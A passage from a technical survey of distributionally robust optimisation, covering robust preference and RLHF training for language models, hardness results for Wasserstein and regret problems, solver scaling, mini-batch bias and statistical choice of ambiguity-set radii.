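TPO combines this penalty with group weights and a Wasserstein ball for prompts, which it represents as embeddings (vectors of numbers). Duality is exact for the prompt ball, but the training algorithm is approximate. It fixes the multiplier λ instead of optimising it, limits how far each prompt can move, and searches for the worst move with a few gradient steps. The value it computes may be above or below the true worst case.

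Jian and Yang tested TPO on data built from texts labelled by emotion, with six groups that a clustering algorithm found. The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted preferences in its worst group. WDPO, an earlier method, uses one Wasserstein ball for the whole preference distribution.

| Method | Group proportions shift | Groups, prompts and preferences all shift |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2% | 76.4% |
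| WDPO | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| TPO, group weights only | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| TPO, label penalty only | 78.0% | 76.1% |
| TPO, prompt moves only | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| TPO, all three | 81.7% | 79.9% |

Group weights alone barely helped, even when only the group proportions changed. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, worst-group accuracy under that shift was 83.4%, the same as for DPO. Most of the gain on Qwen came from moving the prompts, which the method does only approximately.

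### Rankings

Preference data often rank more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, from first place down. Each choice picks one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to e^score. The loss is the negative log-probability of the observed ranking.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, let the adversary shift probability r from the observed ranking to any others, which is a total variation ball around each label. The worst-case loss is exactly

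observed loss + r · (highest loss of any ranking − observed loss)

The term in brackets measures how sensitive the loss is to the ranking. For two responses, it gives the same penalty as before, r · max(m, 0).

With K responses there are K! rankings, but sorting finds the worst one. For a ranking with scores s₁, …, s_K in order, the loss is

Σᵢ log(e^sᵢ + … + e^s_K) − Σᵢ sᵢ

The second sum is the same for every ranking. Placing the lowest scores first maximises every logarithm at once, because the highest scores remain in each later sum. For three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, observed in that order, the loss is 0.72. The reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72, so the worst-case loss for r = 0.05 is 0.87.

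Wu and colleagues prove that training is a convex problem if the scores are linear in the parameters and the lists of responses are fixed. A stochastic subgradient method then comes within ε of the optimum using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². If the model being trained generates the responses, the problem is generally not convex even with linear scores, and they prove only convergence towards a stationary point. The language models in the experiments do not have linear scores, so neither result applies to them.

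The first experiments used UltraFeedback, a data set with four responses per prompt. The researchers corrupted some training rankings, either by swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest ratings or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between Qwen3-8B's scores and clean test rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. KLDPO is a robust version of DPO.

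| Corrupted training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Listwise, r = 0 | Listwise, r = 0.05 | Listwise, r = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close pairs, 40% | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Close pairs, all | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong top response, 40% | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong top response, all | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

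With r = 0.05, robustness slightly lowers the correlation on clean data and clearly helps only when every ranking has the wrong top response. With r = 0.10, the results in every row are worse than without robustness. Most of the advantage over DPO comes from using full rankings.

In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B generated the responses and a fixed reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then judged the trained model's answers against the preferred responses in the data set. With lists of four, the trained model won 23.8% of comparisons at r = 0 and 28.9% at r = 0.05. With pairs, it won 25.0% and 27.7%. Longer lists therefore helped only when combined with robustness, and only slightly.

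### Reweighting parts of a response

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply divergence sets to reinforcement learning. Their baseline, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), rewards individual tokens, the words or word fragments a language model writes. The robust version splits each response into spans wherever the model gave a token a probability below 5%, then trains on the worst reweighting of the span losses in each batch.

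The KL version, with radius 0.01, computes the exact worst-case weights for the batch. The χ² version, with r = 0.1, minimises the mean plus √(r · variance), apart from a small constant for numerical stability. At this radius, the formula is exact only if no span's loss is more than √10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. A span with a lower loss than that effectively gets a negative weight, so training pushes its loss up.

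Both sets contain only reweightings of text the model has just written, not translated questions or harder problems. Duality therefore gives no guarantee for such changes, and only experiments can show whether the method helps. Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics samples and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), the same problems with a prompt to reason step by step, a Spanish translation, competition problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). PPO, DAPO and FlowRL are other reinforcement learning methods.

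| Method | GSM8K | Step by step | Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 73.2% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 18.0% | 26.3% |
| PPO | 73.2% | 75.2% | 65.6% | 17.0% | 25.8% |
| DPO | 73.9% | 76.4% | 66.4% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| FlowRL | 75.9% | 76.2% | 66.0% | 19.2% | 28.8% |
| DAPO | 78.0% | 76.8% | 64.0% | 19.4% | 25.3% |
| Robust, χ² | 78.7% | 79.5% | 66.8% | 22.4% | 27.3% |
| Robust, KL | 77.3% | 77.4% | 67.6% | 18.8% | 26.3% |

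Neither robust version scored below RTO on any of the five tests, and training took only about 17% longer. But each result comes from a single training run, and the largest gain on MATH-500 was 22 of 500 problems. When the χ² version reweighted whole responses instead of spans, its MATH-500 score fell from 22.4% to 18.6%. In a separate test with GSM8K's own training set, neither robust version improved on RTO, which scored 80.2%, compared with 80.1% for the KL version and 79.8% for the χ² version.

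The coding gains over RTO, measured with Qwen3-8B, are harder to credit to robustness, because much of the improvement only makes up for RTO doing worse than simpler training. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, RTO solved 60.6%, the χ² version 69.0% and the KL version 70.2%, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning solved 69.4% and DPO 70.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, RTO solved 37.8%, while the KL version and supervised fine-tuning both solved 40.5%.

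## Where polynomial time ends

The polynomial-time guarantee does not hold for neural networks, and it can also fail for linear models with convex losses. Kuhn and colleagues claim only that Wasserstein problems "often" become finite convex programs that computers can solve or closely approximate in polynomial time. The results for moment and Wasserstein sets need a loss that is convex in the parameters and made of concave pieces in the data. They also need a convex set of models and a convex set S of possible data points with a short description.

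The same tutorial calls the last condition unrestrictive, since finitely many concave functions can approximate any continuous loss on a closed and bounded S to any accuracy. But the number of functions can grow exponentially with the dimension, and the program has constraints for each one.

Most of the counterexamples below are NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

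### A norm penalty that is hard to compute

Suppose a linear model predicts m outputs at once, and the loss is the sum of the absolute errors. If M is the weight matrix and the correct outputs are all zero, the loss at input z is ‖Mz‖₁. This is the maximum of 2^m affine functions, one for each choice of signs for the m outputs.

With p = 1, fixed outputs and unbounded inputs, the worst-case loss is the training loss plus ρ times the Lipschitz modulus. For this loss, the modulus is the maximum of ‖Mz‖₁ over the unit ball ‖z‖ ≤ 1. Because ‖Mz‖₁ is convex, it reaches its maximum at an extreme point of the ball, and the number of extreme points depends on the norm. For example, let M have rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

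| Distance between inputs | Extreme points with d inputs | Modulus for this M |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 2d | 3 |
| Euclidean distance | Infinitely many | 4.24 |
| Largest change in any input | 2^d | 6 |

If we measure a change to the inputs by the sum of absolute changes, we only need to consider moving one input at a time, and the modulus is the largest column sum of absolute weights. If we measure it by the largest absolute change, every input can move at once, and we have to find the combination of signs that gives the largest loss. Here (1, 1) gives a loss of 2 and (1, −1) gives 6. With 60 inputs there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations, and computing the modulus is NP-hard in general.

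Hanasusanto and Kuhn build a hardness proof on this fact in *Conic Programming Reformulations of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Linear Programs over Wasserstein Balls*. In a two-stage problem, the user makes a decision, sees the data, and then solves a second linear program to correct the decision at the lowest cost. That cost is the loss. Let the distance between data points be the a-norm, (Σⱼ|zⱼ|^a)^(1/a), with a > 1, and let b be the number with 1/a + 1/b = 1. The reduction has three steps:

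1. Start from a positive semidefinite matrix M and the problem of finding the largest b-norm of Ms over all vectors s with entries 1 and −1. This problem, matrix-norm maximisation, is NP-hard for every finite b ≥ 1.
2. Let the second stage choose y at cost y₁ + … + y_d, subject to y ≥ Mz and y ≥ −Mz. The cheapest choice is the absolute value of each entry of Mz, so the loss is ‖Mz‖₁.
3. Put a single sample at z = 0 and set ρ = 1. The worst-case loss is then the Lipschitz modulus. Since ‖Mz‖₁ is the largest s·Mz over sign vectors s, and the b-norm is dual to the a-norm, this modulus is the largest b-norm of Ms.

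An algorithm that computes the worst-case loss would therefore solve the matrix problem. The proof does not cover a = 1, because b is then infinite and the matrix problem is easy. Hanasusanto and Kuhn show that when a = 1, the whole problem is a linear program of polynomial size if the data can lie anywhere and affect only the second-stage constraints.

Choosing a different Wasserstein order p does not remove the difficulty. Xie (2019), in *Tractable Reformulations of Distributionally Robust Two-stage Stochastic Programs with ∞−Wasserstein Distance*, proves that with p = ∞ the worst-case loss is NP-hard to compute for every a > 1, even with one sample. Some problem structures are exceptions. For example, if distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, and the uncertain data enter all the second-stage constraints with coefficients of the same sign, then one direction of movement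 is worst for every constraint and a linear program can compute the worst-case loss.

For multi-output regression, the hardness matters only when there are many outputs. Three outputs give eight pieces, which the Wasserstein program handles without trouble.

### A convex program can be NP-hard

Convex programs of polynomial size can still be NP-hard to solve. For 2-Wasserstein balls with Euclidean distance and data in a polyhedron, Hanasusanto and Kuhn rewrite a large class of two-stage problems exactly as convex programs of polynomial size. These programs require certain matrices A to be copositive, meaning vᵀAv ≥ 0 for every vector v with no negative entries. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is copositive, since vᵀAv = 2v₁v₂, but it is not positive semidefinite. Copositive matrices form a convex set, but optimising over that set is NP-hard in general.

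A tractable substitute requires A to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, and the converse holds for matrices up to size 4 × 4. For larger matrices, the substitute gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In random tests with up to 64 uncertain quantities, the bound was at most 3.7% too high on average at each problem size the solver could handle. An older approximation, which restricts the second-stage decisions to quadratic functions of the data, was often more than 100% too high.

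### Binary data and binary decisions

If the data are binary, S is not convex, and finding the worst-case loss can be NP-hard even when the loss is a single concave piece. An artificial example is the loss −|3z₁ + 5z₂ + 8z₃ − 9| with a radius large enough to reach every possible point. If each z can be any number between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss is 0, at (1/3, 0, 1) for example. If each z must be 0 or 1, the closest sum to 9 is 8, so the worst-case loss is −1. With a longer list of whole-number coefficients, the worst-case loss is 0 exactly when some of them add up to the target, and deciding whether any do is NP-hard.

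With binary inputs, the problem remains tractable for a linear model with the absolute loss, because each flipped input changes the prediction by a separate amount. Xie finds other tractable cases, in which every corner of a certain polyhedron has whole-number coordinates, so allowing the adversary to use fractions does not increase the worst-case loss. Without such conditions, binary data can make the problem NP-hard. The choice of distance also matters. If distance is the largest change in any input and p = ∞, a radius below 1 allows no flips, while a radius of 1 allows every input of every sample to flip.

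Binary decisions can make optimisation hard even when the ambiguity set only reweights the samples. The expected cost of a route through a network is the sum of the expected costs of its links, so minimising it is an ordinary shortest-path problem, which is easy. Jackiewicz, Kasperski and Zieliński (2023), in *Wasserstein robust combinatorial optimization problems*, show that minimising the conditional value-at-risk instead is NP-hard for every α strictly between 0 and 1, even at a Wasserstein radius of zero. Since this risk measure is the worst-case expected cost under a cap on the sample weights, reweighting alone is enough to make the route problem hard. If routes could be split into fractions, the problem would be a linear program.

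### Worst-case regret

DRO can be too cautious when good outcomes matter as much as bad ones. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) give the example of a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand is roughly Gaussian, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. ERM orders 116.6 papers, and DRO with a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius 10 orders 111.5. For most Gaussian demand distributions in the ball, the ERM order earns more.

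They therefore study regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest expected loss that any model could achieve under the same distribution. The worst-case regret of w is

sup over Q in 𝒫 of { E_Q[ℓ(w; z)] − min over v of E_Q[ℓ(v; z)] }

It is convex in w if the loss is, by the same argument as for the worst-case loss. Computing it for a given w is the hard part. We can rewrite it as the largest value over v of

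h(v) = sup over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(v; z)]

For a fixed Q, the expectation is concave in v and so easy to maximise, but a supremum of concave functions is generally not concave. Suppose we estimate a single number using the absolute loss |w − z|, with one sample at 0, w = 0 and p = 1. Then h(v) is |v| when |v| ≤ ρ and 2ρ − |v| otherwise, so it has peaks at v = ρ and v = −ρ with a dip between them.

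Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that, for the one-dimensional newsvendor problem, h is concave on either side of w. We can therefore search each side separately, which gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every finite p. They also prove that computing the worst-case regret in higher dimensions is NP-hard, even when the losses are maxima of affine functions, p = 1, and distance is the sum of absolute changes. The ordinary worst-case loss remains tractable for the same losses and the same ball.

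Some regret problems can be solved despite this hardness. For strictly convex quadratic losses and p ≥ 2, the ERM solution minimises the worst-case regret at every radius, so the regret need not be computed. For the hard cases, the paper gives a convex approximation whose error is at most proportional to the radius.

### When the robust problem is easier

Sometimes DRO is easier than minimising the expected loss under a known distribution. Let the d coordinates of z be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the loss be max(0, a·z − b) for a fixed vector a and number b. Computing the expected loss is #P-hard, according to a result that Hanasusanto and Kuhn cite. The exact formula adds or subtracts a term for each of the unit cube's 2^d corners, about a million when d = 20.

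Now suppose we know only that each coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and has mean 1/2. The loss has two affine pieces, so we can find the worst-case loss by solving a linear program whose size grows linearly with d. For suitable norms, a linear program also gives the worst-case loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball around N samples. The worst distribution needs only a few atoms, so the program contains no high-dimensional integral.

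However, the answer is less accurate. With one coordinate, a = 1 and b = 1/2, the expected loss is 1/8 under the uniform distribution but can be as high as 1/4 when only the mean is known.

This advantage also holds only when the integral is computed exactly. Averaging the loss over 10,000 random draws estimates it with a standard error of 1% of the loss's standard deviation, in any number of dimensions. ERM also replaces the integral with a sample average, and it takes less computation than DRO.

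### Polynomial is not the same as fast

General-purpose solvers usually use interior-point methods. These take a few dozen steps, and each step solves a system of linear equations with roughly as many unknowns as the program has variables. For the 43,021 variables of the earlier Wasserstein regression program, storing a full matrix of coefficients takes about 15 gigabytes. With ten times as many samples, storing the matrix takes about 100 times the memory, and solving the system takes about 1,000 times the arithmetic.

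Good solvers avoid most of this work when the matrix consists mainly of zeros. In the regression program, only w and λ link the samples, so the work per step can grow roughly in proportion to N, though every step must still process every sample. Semidefinite programs are harder because all the entries of a matrix interact. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a robust problem can also be in a harder class of programs than the original. For example, fixing means and covariances can turn a problem with simple quadratic constraints into a semidefinite program.

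Hanasusanto and Kuhn measured how the semidefinite approximation of their copositive program scales, using the commercial solver MOSEK on an eight-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Each sample adds its own matrix constraint, and with 64 uncertain quantities these constraints contain 139 × 139 blocks. The table shows the results for 100 random problems of each size.

| Samples | Average time when solved | Share solved |
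|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 minutes | 100% |
| 10 | 52 minutes | 95% |
| 20 | 1.6 hours | 48% |
| 40 | 3.1 hours | 6% |
| 80 | 5.5 hours | 1% |
| 160 | – | 0% |

The failures came from numerical difficulties in the solver. Doubling the number of samples roughly doubled the time, but the dimension mattered far more. With five samples, the average time was 2.3 seconds for 16 uncertain quantities, 41.5 seconds for 32 and 1,376 seconds for 64. These timings date from 2017, and newer computers would be faster, but increases like the roughly thirtyfold one from 32 to 64 quantities would soon cancel out that gain.

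Cutting-plane methods keep the program small by starting with a short list of data points. They solve the program for that list, find the data point that most violates the constraints, add it and repeat. In theory, the number of rounds can be exponential in the number of parameters, but Kuhn and colleagues report that a few rounds are often enough in practice.

First-order methods use only gradients and never solve a large system of equations. They typically need on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the optimum, so one more correct digit takes 100 times as many steps. An interior-point method gains a digit in a few steps, but training rarely needs many digits. For logistic regression over 1-Wasserstein balls, Li, Huang and So developed a first-order method that alternates between updates that take little computation. Kuhn and colleagues report that it was several orders of magnitude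 faster than general-purpose solvers.

### Why mini-batches underestimate the worst case

Large models train on mini-batches, small random subsets of the data. In expectation, a mini-batch's average loss equals that of the full data, but its worst-case loss is too low. In the running example, the mean loss over the worst 40% of the samples is 3.5. If we instead compute the worst case within each mini-batch by the same rule, the average over all possible batches is as follows.

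| Samples in the batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worst-case loss | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.35 | 3.5 |

A batch of one has nothing to reweight, so it gives the ordinary training loss. In a batch of two, all the weight goes to the larger loss, which averages 3 over the ten possible pairs.

The bias has the same cause as the optimizer's curse. The dual of the worst case minimises an expression over λ₀, and that expression averages max(0, ℓᵢ − λ₀) over the samples. For a fixed λ₀, a batch gives the right value on average, but choosing the best λ₀ separately for each batch can only lower that average. The same argument covers every divergence set. Taking more steps does not remove the bias, because training then minimises the average batch objective, which is less robust than the intended one. Jin and colleagues' method for language models finds the worst weights within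 each batch, so it also optimises a batch objective of this kind.

One remedy is to train λ₀ and λ along with w. The objective is then a plain average over the samples, so mini-batches give unbiased gradients, but these gradients are noisy. With α = 0.01, only about one sample in a hundred has a loss above λ₀ and affects w. For the KL divergence, the gradient contains the factor exp((ℓᵢ − λ₀)/λ), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for a loss 4 above λ₀ when λ = 0.1. Kuhn and colleagues note that stochastic gradient methods are unstable on this dual problem.

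Namkoong and Duchi therefore returned to the original game in 2016. Their algorithm stores a weight for every sample and draws samples according to these weights. After each draw, it updates the model to lower that sample's loss and updates the weights to favour samples with high losses. The algorithm avoids the batch bias, but it needs a fixed data set whose samples it can revisit.

Multilevel Monte Carlo methods correct small batches with occasional larger ones. In the example, going from one sample to two raises the average worst-case loss by 1, and going from two to four raises it by 0.35. The method starts with the loss of a single sample, picks one of these two corrections with equal probability, estimates it from a batch of two or four samples respectively, and adds twice that estimate. The result averages 2 + 1 + 0.35 = 3.35, the same as for batches of four. Half the time it needs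 only two samples, but it is again noisier.

### Stochastic training with Wasserstein sets

For Wasserstein sets, the dual is already an average over the samples once λ is fixed. Mini-batches therefore cause no bias, provided that we find the worst move of each sample exactly. Sinha and co-authors make this possible for smooth neural networks by fixing a large λ. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most H per unit of Euclidean distance, then for λ > H/2 the function

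ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖₂²

is strictly concave in z, and gradient ascent finds its maximum efficiently. The restriction to large λ means that the method covers only small radii.

Fixing λ also makes the radius change during training. For the squared loss in the running example, the worst-case move of sample i has length |w·eᵢ|/(λ − w²), where eᵢ is the sample's residual. With λ = 53, the 2-Wasserstein radius is 0.1 at slope w = 2 but only 0.07 at w = 1.5.

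Another approach smooths the inner problem by replacing the maximum over z with a log-mean-exp over random perturbations of each sample. This avoids the search for a maximum, but averaging only a few perturbations inside the logarithm again gives an estimate that is too low on average. Vincent, Azizian and co-authors released a Python library for training related Wasserstein models in 2024, so users no longer have to derive and program the dual themselves.

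## How large the set should be

The radius of an ambiguity set determines the regularisation weight, which is proportional to ρ for a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius ρ and to √r for a χ² ball of radius r. At radius zero, DRO is the same as ERM. If the radius is too large, the fitted model no longer depends on the data.

The radius of the set is a distance between distributions, so users can choose it using statistical theory. An ordinary penalty weight has no meaning outside the training problem, so users usually find it by trial and error.

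### Containing the true distribution

The most direct approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution P, so that the worst-case loss of every model is at least its true loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues calculate the radius from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin on how fast the empirical distribution approaches P. The theorem requires light tails, meaning that exp(‖z − z₀‖^a) has a finite mean for some a > 1 and some fixed point z₀. Bounded and Gaussian data satisfy this condition.

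Let W be the 1-Wasserstein distance between P and the empirical distribution of N samples, each with d ≥ 2 input features and one output. For ρ ≤ 1,

probability that W ≥ ρ is at most c₁ · exp(−c₂ · N · ρ^(d+1))

Setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving for ρ gives

ρ = ( log(c₁/η) / (c₂N) )^(1/(d+1))

once N is at least log(c₁/η)/c₂. A ball of this radius contains P with probability at least 1 − η. The guarantee then holds for all models at once, however complex they are. If η also shrinks at a suitable rate, such as exp(−√N), the robust solution converges to the best one under P, which moment sets cannot ensure.

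The radius shrinks only as N^(−1/(d+1)), so halving it takes 2^(d+1) times as much data, or about two million times as much for 20 features. The table compares this factor with N^(−1/2).

| Input features | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| N^(−1/2), any number | 0.032 | 0.001 |

A better proof cannot remove this problem, because the samples are far from most of the distribution. Suppose 20 inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest change in any input. The region within distance t of a sample has volume at most (2t)²⁰. With a million samples and t = 0.24, these regions cover less than half the unit cube. At least half the probability mass is then more than 0.24 from every sample, so any ball that contains P has a radius of at least 0.12.

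For a linear model with 20 weights of size 1 and the absolute loss, that radius gives a norm penalty of at least 0.12 × 20 = 2.4, while the model's predictions have a standard deviation of only 1.3. Even with a million samples, the penalty would prevent the model from learning most of what it otherwise could.

The rate improves only in special cases, such as when P has finitely many outcomes. The formula is also hard to use because c₁ and c₂ depend on the tails of the unknown distribution.

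A better centre might allow a smaller ball. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) replaces the empirical distribution with the output of a predictive model and uses a second model to predict the radius. The guarantee holds for any centre as long as the ball contains P with the stated probability, so the user has to calibrate the predicted radius.

### Bounding the loss instead

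Kuhn and colleagues point out that containing the true distribution P is sufficient for a ball to give a valid bound on the loss, but not necessary. They add that, as the sample grows, the smallest radius that gives a valid bound often shrinks much faster than the radius needed to contain P.

To see why, suppose the data are standard Gaussian, distance is Euclidean, and a fixed model's loss has Lipschitz modulus Λ in the data. By a classical inequality, the training loss is more than t below the true loss with probability at most exp(−Nt²/(2Λ²)). If the worst-case loss is the training loss plus ρΛ, setting t = ρΛ cancels Λ, so the worst-case loss is below the true loss with probability at most exp(−Nρ²/2). A radius of ρ = 2.45/√N makes this bound 5% in any dimension.

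This calculation applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. To cover the trained model, we need the bound to hold for all candidate models at once. A standard approach is to place a grid over the parameters, fine enough that every model is within about 1/N of a grid point. The grid has on the order of N^d points, and requiring the bound to hold at all of them adds about d·log N to log(1/η). With d = 20 and N = 10,000, the radius rises from 0.024 to about 0.19, ignoring constants. The models between grid points add an error of order 1/N.

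Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove a bound of this type for linear models with p = 1. In addition to light tails, they assume the following:

- The loss has a finite Lipschitz modulus, and the inputs (in regression, also the outputs) can take any value.
- No weight can differ by more than B between two candidate models.
- The dual norm of w, or of (w, −1) in regression, is at least b > 0. This always holds for some b in regression, but in classification it rules out models with very small weights.
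- N is at least (16d/c₄)² and at least 16·log(c₃/η)/c₄, where c₃ and c₄ depend only on the tails.

Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the worst-case loss bounds the true loss of every candidate model if

ρ ≥ (2B / (b√N)) · [ M·d·A + √( (½·d·log N + log(c₃/η)) / c₄ ) ]

Here A bounds the mean in the light-tail condition, and M is the largest dual norm of a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which is 1 for the usual norms. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, halving this radius takes four times as much data for any d. Results like this are often called dimension-free because the exponent of N does not depend on d. However, the first term in the brackets is proportional to d, and N must be at least of order d².

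For more general losses, Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that when p is between 1 and 2, a radius of order 1/√N is enough, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, every model then satisfies

true loss ≤ worst-case loss + a term of order 1/N

The proof generalises the Gaussian calculation. If P satisfies a suitable "transportation-information inequality", the loss's variation controls how far the training loss can differ from the true loss. This variation is the Lipschitz modulus for p = 1 and the root mean square of the gradient norms for p = 2. DRO penalises these quantities, so its penalty covers the error. Gao then extends the bound to all models, using either a grid or a finer measure of complexity that accounts for each loss's variation. The theory also covers kernel methods and gradient penalties for neural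 networks, although the constants still depend on the class of models.

Wu and colleagues use the structure of linear models to handle every Wasserstein order p, as well as risk measures such as the conditional value-at-risk. A linear classifier's loss depends on the data only through the margin y(w·x). As the data distribution ranges over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ with fixed labels, the distribution of the margin ranges over exactly a one-dimensional ball of radius ρ‖w‖\_*. For a fixed w, it is therefore enough for this one-dimensional ball to contain the true distribution of the margin.

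For p = 1, this takes a radius of order N^(−1/2). The 2022 version of the paper gives the same rate for every p, but Stefansson and colleagues describe the general rate as N^(−1/(2p)), with N^(−1/2) only under conditions that exclude the squared loss. To see where the slower rate comes from, suppose a number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 10,000 samples contain 50.5% ones. Matching the true distribution then requires moving a mass of 0.005 a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.005 for p = 1 but √0.005 ≈ 0.07 for p = 2.

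### The smallest ball that makes the true parameters optimal

Blanchet and colleagues make a weaker demand on the ball. It should contain some distribution under which the true parameters w\* are optimal, but this need not be P. Their method, called robust Wasserstein profile inference, has four steps for least squares:

1. Write down the condition that makes w optimal under a distribution Q, which is E_Q[(y − w·x)x] = 0. The true distribution satisfies it for w = w\*.
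2. For any w, let D(w) be the 2-Wasserstein distance from the empirical distribution to the nearest distribution that satisfies the condition. Only inputs can move.
3. Call w plausible at radius ρ if D(w) ≤ ρ, so that w is optimal under some distribution in the ball.
4. Choose the smallest ρ that makes w\* plausible with a probability such as 95%. This is the 95% quantile of D(w\*).

In the running example, the least-squares slope is 1.5. Moving the five inputs by −0.13, 0.19, −0.13, 0.19 and 0.51 changes it to 2. The root mean square of these moves is 0.27, and no smaller change gives a slope of 2, so that slope is plausible at any radius of 0.27 or more.

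For a fixed number of features, the radius needed for w\* is of order 1/√N, because the moves only have to correct one average per parameter, whereas matching the true distribution would mean matching infinitely many degrees of freedom. The plausible parameters form a confidence region for w\*, and the DRO solution lies in it.

Since w\* is unknown, we cannot compute D(w\*) directly. Blanchet and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of N·D(w\*)² and an upper bound that does not contain w\*. If the noise e is Gaussian and independent of the inputs, the bound is

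(π/(π − 2)) · ‖Z‖²

where Z is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance matrix E[xxᵀ]. The user estimates this matrix from the training inputs, simulates Z many times, takes the 95% quantile of the bound, divides it by N and takes the square root. The result is ρ, which is also the penalty weight in the square-root Lasso if distance is the largest change in any feature.

The noise level does not appear in the bound because its two effects cancel. Noisier outputs put the samples further from the optimality condition, in proportion to the noise. But they also increase the residuals e = y − w·x in the same proportion, and moving an input by Δ changes (y − w·x)x by about eΔ, so each move has a larger effect. The ordinary Lasso lacks this cancellation, so setting its penalty from theory requires an estimate of the noise.

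With many standardised features, the bound gives an explicit weight,

ρ = 1.66 · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √N

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of a standard Gaussian and 1 − α is the confidence level. The paper states the formula with the larger factor π/(π − 2) ≈ 2.75, but its own theorem implies the square root of that number. For 300 features and 95% confidence, the weight is 0.33 with 350 samples and 0.062 with 10,000. A hundred times as many features would raise it by only about 27%.

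Blanchet and colleagues compared this choice with cross-validation, which tries many weights and keeps the one that best predicts held-out parts of the training data. In their simulation, only three features affected the output, and the noise had a variance of 100. The table shows the mean squared error on 10,000 test samples, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Features | Training samples | Profile inference | Cross-validation | Least squares |
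|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 350 | 122.6 | 117.3 | 702.7 |
| 300 | 700 | 118.0 | 115.5 | 178.4 |
| 300 | 3,500 | 108.4 | 113.8 | 114.8 |
| 300 | 10,000 | 106.0 | 112.8 | 107.7 |
| 600 | 350 | 109.5 | 104.5 | – |
| 600 | 700 | 103.2 | 99.9 | 699.1 |
| 600 | 3,500 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 102.0 |
| 600 | 10,000 | 94.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |

Choosing the weight by profile inference or cross-validation works far better than least squares when samples are scarce. Profile inference's error is 2% to 5% higher than cross-validation's with 350 or 700 samples, and 2% to 6% lower with more. Profile inference also needs only one fit.

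The results with many samples are odd, however. With 300 features and 10,000 samples, cross-validation did worse than least squares, even though a weight close to zero would have nearly matched it. Perhaps none of the candidate weights was that small. Since no model can have an expected error below the noise variance of 100, the lowest figures for 600 features must partly depend on which test samples were drawn.

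The worst-case loss exceeded the lowest possible error of 100 in 96.3% to 97.7% of runs, slightly more than the intended 95%. On a diabetes data set with 64 features, using 142 of the 442 patients for training, profile inference had a test error of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 for least squares.

### Error rates at finite sample sizes

The limit behind profile inference describes what happens as N grows, and the fitted model's error at a given N needs a separate argument. In September 2026, Stefansson and colleagues supplied one for least squares with fixed outputs and every p from 2 to ∞. They assume y = w\*·x + ε and bound the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions at the training inputs. The radius must exceed

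2 · ‖Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ‖ / ( N^(1/p) · (Σᵢ |εᵢ|^q)^(1/q) )

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Doubling all the noise terms doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the threshold again does not depend on the noise level. Above it, the error is at most

6 · ((1/N) · Σᵢ |εᵢ|^q)^(1/q) · ρ · ‖w\*‖\_* + 2ρ² · ‖w\*‖\_*²

If the noise is Gaussian, the features lie between −M and M, and distance is the largest change in any feature, then a radius slightly above 3.54 · M · √(log(d/γ)/N) exceeds the threshold with probability at least 1 − 4γ. With this radius, the error is of order 1/√N. For 300 features that are each 1 or −1, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.113, compared with 0.062 from profile inference.

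With the same radius, the error can fall as fast as 1/N. This requires that only a few true weights are nonzero, and that no weighted sum of the features in which a few weights dominate is close to zero across the samples. In simulations with 10 independent features, the error fell at this rate for p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞. With two suitably correlated features, it fell only as 1/√N. The rates are the same for every p, so they are not a reason to prefer any one value.

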